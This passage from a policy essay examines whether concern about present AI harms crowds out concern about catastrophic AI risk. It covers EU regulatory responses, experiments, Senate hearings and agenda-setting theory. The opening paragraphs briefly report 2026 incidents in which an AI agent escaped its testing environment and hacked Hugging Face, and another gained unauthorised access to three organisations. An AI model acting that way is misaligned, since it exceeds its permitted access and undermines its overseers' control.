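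After the summer's incidents with AI agents, the Commission took a harder tone. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. By mid-October it had sent information requests to OpenAI, about an agent that escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, about a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

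In late November the Commission was still gathering information, and had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter in which three safety-minded organisations and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go on to evaluations, fines and market bans if necessary. The signatories pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, similarly worries that providers still decide for themselves what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these decisions so that officials could at least see and compare them.

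The code gives "responsible" a narrow but useful meaning. Signatories with systemic-risk models must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that this management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for assigning them and says companies must give the people in these jobs enough money, staff, information and computing power. The original RAISE Act similarly called for developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance.

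Civil-liberties groups have waited longest. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026, but a package of amendments postponed them to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028. Some organisations will have to assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, and the Commission was still consulting on the form for that assessment in November. The rules on frontier models and training data kept their original date.

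## Surveys, hearings and agenda studies: does one AI concern displace another?

In the American, British and European cases, the evidence of displacement was mostly what particular people said about one bill. Other researchers have looked for displacement in experiments, hearing transcripts and counts of news stories. Most of them asked whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and lost jobs. The suspicion about "responsible AI" is the reverse, that attention to present harms pushes aside concern about catastrophe.

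### What extinction headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They preregistered 69 hypotheses, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

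One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated each kind of outcome separately.

In the first experiment, participants rated what AI was capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they later asked about likelihood and impact as well. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The last column shows roughly how easily chance alone could produce such a result, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

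| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause existential risks** | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| **AI's capability to cause present harms** | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
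| **Likelihood of present harms** | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| **Impact of present harms** | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not clearly reduce concern about present harms on any measure, and in the first experiment they increased it. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

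The drop of 0.42 only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it, but that experiment included no Britons, so a real effect among British readers remains possible. Participants also saw only five headlines, and people who read such stories every week for a year might react differently.

### The experiment nobody has reported

For the label "responsible AI", the more relevant question is whether reading about present harms makes people worry less about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read headlines about present harms, but they give no estimate in the text of their article of how this affected concern about extinction. They also measured support for a petition for "responsible AI development" but do not discuss the result. Their data and code are in a public archive, so researchers could work out both results without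 recruiting new participants.

No published experiment seems to have set out to test whether messages about harms such as job loss reduce fear of extinction from AI. The nearest is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people. It argues that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. But the study was looking for messages that mobilise people, and a message about jobs could do that while leaving readers more, less or equally afraid of extinction.

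*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on Hoes and Gilardi's study, agrees with the study about the public but argues that in Washington, concerns about AI "ethics" are "poisoning the well" for existential risk. It says the word "safety" now puts off the Trump administration and many people in Congress, who will listen to the argument about extinction once somebody gets the chance to explain it.

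The writer offers no figures, but the AI Action Plan fits the claim fairly well, since it removed diversity from the federal risk framework and kept tests for national security risks. If the claim is right, the damage comes from association rather than lost attention. Safety advocates would then do better with a label that opponents of "woke AI" do not already dislike, and "responsible AI" may not be one.

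### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction usually do so in interviews and opinion pieces. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns their case into a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has the four effects listed in the table. The second is that if it does, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

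Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, so he has an interest in the argument failing. He and his colleagues ask three questions about each effect:

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More hype and investment** | Yes, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can pay for both kinds of work |
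| **Technology executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves** | Partly, though academics, politicians and others also signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Probably not, since executives dominate policy debates in other industries too | It could |
| **Companies steer discussion towards future risks** | Little evidence | Companies seem to prefer other tactics, such as agreements that keep staff quiet | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
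| **Politicians legislate for future AI** | Apparently not, since California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | The veto suggests not | In principle |

They also reject the second premise, because attention need not be zero-sum and a large risk can lead people to think about the smaller ones that might contribute to it. They concede some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which may do nothing about a model that escapes control.

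Some of these replies are weaker than others. OpenAI's agreements with its staff, which whistleblowers reported in 2024, show that it wanted to control what employees told regulators, but not that its executives avoided talking about extinction in public. The third effect has become easier to believe since 2025. The heads of the leading companies now often talk about future dangers, and Amodei's five principles for legislation mostly concern them. But he and several of his competitors ask for binding law, which counts against the second effect. California has since passed a law on frontier models, so its governor's earlier veto no longer represents the state's position.

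*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes the critics' view further, describing existential-risk talk as an ideological distraction from surveillance by technology companies and from an investment bubble. It argues that the public comes to accept present harms in exchange for avoiding an apocalypse. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not make this trade. The 2025 paper also predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked real computer systems, so its complaint that existential claims lack empirical support no longer holds up well.

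Swoboda and colleagues' three questions apply equally well to "responsible AI". In Britain, where the copyright dispute helped delay a safety bill, all three answers suggest that one concern displaced the other, but only for part of the delay.

### Can an institution be distracted when its members are not?

Hoes and Gilardi surveyed individuals, so their results don't show what happens to the agendas and budgets of institutions. A person can fear two things at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on copyright has less time for other issues. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

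Definitions can let one concern displace another without anyone changing their mind. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if people define AI safety as the prevention of future catastrophes, research on present harms automatically loses priority and officials leave out experts on those harms when they seek advice. By the same reasoning, an agency that defines responsible AI as fairness, accountability and transparency has no reason to invite anyone who studies loss of control. Both are inferences from definitions, and someone still needs to check them against actual invitation lists.

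*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) uses institutional data on a related subject, comparing research on the moral status of robots with research on algorithmic harm. It finds similar numbers of publications but large differences in funding and in uptake by policymakers. The paper explicitly does not conclude that one field displaced the other, which is right because funders may have had separate reasons for each decision.

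*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee found fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems. The committee did not rule out catastrophe. But its advice might well lead a legislator to put off a frontier AI bill for fear of distraction, in which case the warning would itself divert some attention from catastrophic risk.

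### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a legislature at work. In 2023 and 2024 a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI, with 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then went through the testimony in passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. Three beliefs kept coming up among industry witnesses, and senators adopted them:

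- AI will bring tremendous benefits, such as cures for cancer.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies must lead, under light regulation that suits American values.

Leach concludes that these beliefs, which concerned AI's future benefits rather than the risk of extinction, pushed present harms such as discrimination and environmental damage out of view. Warnings of extinction fared little better. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." If Leach is right, optimism about AI crowded out both concerns, and people who look only for competition between the two will miss that effect.

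The study has weaknesses. Leach set out to find beliefs that served industry and quotes representative examples without counting how often each belief occurred. Leach gives industry's share of the witnesses as ten out of 16 but mentions 21 people when describing the method, and ten of 21 would be just under half. Leach also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that general AI would be worth $14 quadrillion as a sign that he shared the industry's optimism. But Russell called that sum "a huge magnet" and had signed a call for a six-month pause, so the estimate sounds more like an explanation of why companies will not stop.

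Leach did not measure how much time went to catastrophe and how much to copyright, but the witness list gives a rough idea. Amodei, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, all known for warning of catastrophic risk, appeared together at the second hearing. The fourth was about journalism, and its witnesses included Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance and the chief executive of Condé Nast. The subcommittee had time for both subjects, though nobody can say how it would have used the fourth hearing if publishers had not wanted one.

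### Frames in the press, on Twitter and in interviews

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) worked on a far larger scale, with millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024. They used software to sort the texts into topics by meaning, and discussed the topics with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three debates, about whether AI comes from human design or sheer scale, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and what to do with it, in particular whether to slow down or speed up.

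The third debate can put people who fear different harms on the same side. A publisher who wants developers to wait for licences and a safety advocate who wants them to wait for tests are both on the slower side. That may be why such groups could join forces against the moratorium on state laws. The interviewees also found it hard to trade off priorities, as one would expect if concerns compete. But Anthis and colleagues built a theory from their material and did not test whether one frame shrank as another grew.

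Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, counted frames of innovation, ethics (which included safety) and competition with other countries in American texts from 2017 to 2019. The shares below are calculated from his counts.

| | Texts about AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tweets by the public** | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
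| **Tweets by members of Congress** | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| **New York Times articles** | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |

The newspaper's shares add up to well over 100 percent because a typical article contained more than two of the frames. A tweet has room for fewer, so whether frames compete depends partly on the length of the text. A 500-page defence bill may, like a newspaper article, have room for several.

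Schiff also checked whether the public's attention or Congress's moved first. When the public talked more about AI in general or its economic side, members of Congress later did the same. More public talk about ethics did not lead to more in Congress, much as thousands of letters about copyright had no visible effect on the AI Action Plan. His data end before ChatGPT's release, and he notes that a separate "AI safety" frame became popular only later.

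### Why attention may still be limited

Zhu (1992), *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, makes the best-known case for displacement, though it does not concern AI. Zhu argued that public attention is a zero-sum game, in which one issue rises only if another falls. He distinguished five agendas, those of interest groups, the media, the audience, individual policymakers and policy itself, and argued that all are limited. A 22-minute network newscast had room for 12 to 15 stories. When pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average respondent named no more than four or five. The policy agenda, which Zhu would measure by budgets, is the most limited.

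He expressed the theory as an equation for the change in the public's concern about an issue from one week to the next:

change in P = b × Σ(M × Q) − c × Σ(N × P)

P is the share of people who name the issue as the country's most important problem, and Q is the share who name a rival issue. M is the amount of news about the issue, and N is the amount about the rival. All four are values from the week before, and the sums run over all the rivals. The first half of the equation is recruitment, in which people who had been worried about something else switch to the issue because of news about it. The second half is defection, in which people switch from the issue to a rival because of news about the rival. The numbers b and c measure the strength of recruitment and defection, respectively.

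Zhu tested the theory on the budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession over 48 weeks from June 1990, using 16 national polls and counts of stories in the New York Times and on three television networks. The deficit and the war did compete, as news about each drew people who had been worried about the other, with similar strength (0.53 for deficit news and 0.47 for war news).

By contrast, news about the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about their effect on the economy. Zhu wrote that four of his six relationships were competitive, but two of those four were not statistically significant. That leaves two clear cases of competition and two in which news about one issue clearly raised concern about another.

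His measure also favoured a finding of competition, because the polls asked for the single most important problem. Zhu acknowledged other limits, including that his three issues made up only 40 percent of the public's answers and that national totals cannot show what any individual did. He also cited a study in which news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either unrelated or mutually reinforcing.

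Harms from AI look more like those diseases than like a war and a deficit. A reporter who writes about a chatbot that endangered a child can easily mention escaped models in the next paragraph, much as reporters in 1990 turned from the war to the recession. AI concerns probably compete more with issues outside AI than with each other. AI ranked low among voters' concerns in 2026, so a senator is more likely to spend an hour on the cost of living than on harm to artists or the risk of extinction.

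### How rarely lobbyists change what an issue is about

One way to displace catastrophic risk would be to redefine the debate about frontier models as a debate about something else. Political scientists describe many such moves. In a famous one, Senator Warren Magnuson did not have the votes to keep nerve gas out of the United States on the grounds that it was dangerous, so he argued that the president had ignored the Senate's rights, and won.

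Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Washington*, objected that nobody knew how often reframing happens, because scholars collect the successful cases. They followed 98 issues, conducting more than 300 interviews, and checked 18 to 24 months later whether people were still arguing about them in the same terms. They concluded that full or partial reframing was "exceedingly rare". The team had selected the issues at random, as a later paper by Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues stresses, so the result does not depend on researchers picking striking examples. They later published the project as a book, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009).

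Reframing an issue is hard, even for presidents, partly because opponents can answer with a frame of their own. When George W. Bush's plan for private Social Security accounts became unpopular, the White House began calling them "personal" accounts, but the new name never caught on. A trade association with a slogan about responsible AI is unlikely to do better. British copyright holders did get their subject into the plans for a frontier bill, but through votes in the House of Lords rather than a new frame.

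This evidence covers only one mechanism, however. An issue can also lose support without any change in how people understand it. The House of Representatives supported a giant particle accelerator in 1991 but voted against it a year later because members had become more worried about the budget deficit, although their view of the physics had not changed. The agents that escaped in 2026 seem to have had a similar effect in the other direction, giving more weight to an argument that safety advocates had been making for years.

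Berry and colleagues also found that the way an issue is first framed tends to last. This gives an advantage to whoever defines a subject early, as companies did with their lists of responsible AI principles. But concerns about copyright and catastrophe entered the debate later, so the early definition of AI policy was less durable than the finding suggests.

### A study that could settle it

Measuring the same legislators before and after a sudden burst of attention to one concern would give much better evidence. Two bursts would be enough to test for displacement in both directions. The June 2025 court rulings on training data brought copyright into the news, and the incidents of summer 2026 did the same for loss of control.

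The researchers would collect everything each member of Congress said or wrote about AI in public from January 2025 to the end of 2026, including bills, amendments, hearing questions and press releases. They would do the same for British MPs and peers, since a result from one country might reflect that country's party politics.

They would code each passage for every concern it raises, with separate codes for catastrophic risk, copyright, civil rights, children, jobs and promised benefits. They would also record whether it asks for a binding rule and whether it uses the word "responsible". Two people who did not know the dates would code a sample by hand, and a model would code the rest once its codes matched theirs closely enough. A keyword search would miss passages as vaguely worded as Anthropic's lobbying filing.

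For the copyright burst, the researchers would compare members who have many publishers, studios or musicians in their constituencies with members who have few, over the three months before and after. If copyright displaces catastrophic risk, the first group should talk more about copyright and less about catastrophic risk than the second, while their total output on AI stays about the same. For the incidents of 2026, the researchers would test whether catastrophic risk displaces copyright.

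It would count against displacement if copyright passages rose, total output on AI rose by about as much, and passages on catastrophe stayed level or increased. Finding "no significant change" in passages on catastrophe would not be enough, since a small or noisy sample could produce that result even if they had fallen. The researchers would have to say in advance how large a fall would matter, perhaps a tenth, and then show that their data rule out a fall that large.

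A cheap survey experiment could test the missing direction. One group would read a publishers' advertisement headed "Support Responsible AI", a second would read the same advertisement without the word "responsible", a third would read an article about extinction, and a fourth would read nothing. All four groups would rate each risk separately, then again a month later. Extinction headlines raised concern by a quarter of a point in Hoes and Gilardi's study, so the experiment would need to be large enough to detect a fall of that size.

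Neither study would explain why a particular bill stalled, because ministers and committee chairs do not announce most of their reasons. Finding those reasons requires the drafts. The British government never published its short frontier AI bill, but its internal papers from the first half of 2025 would show whether the testing duty was ready when ministers decided to delay it until they could address copyright.
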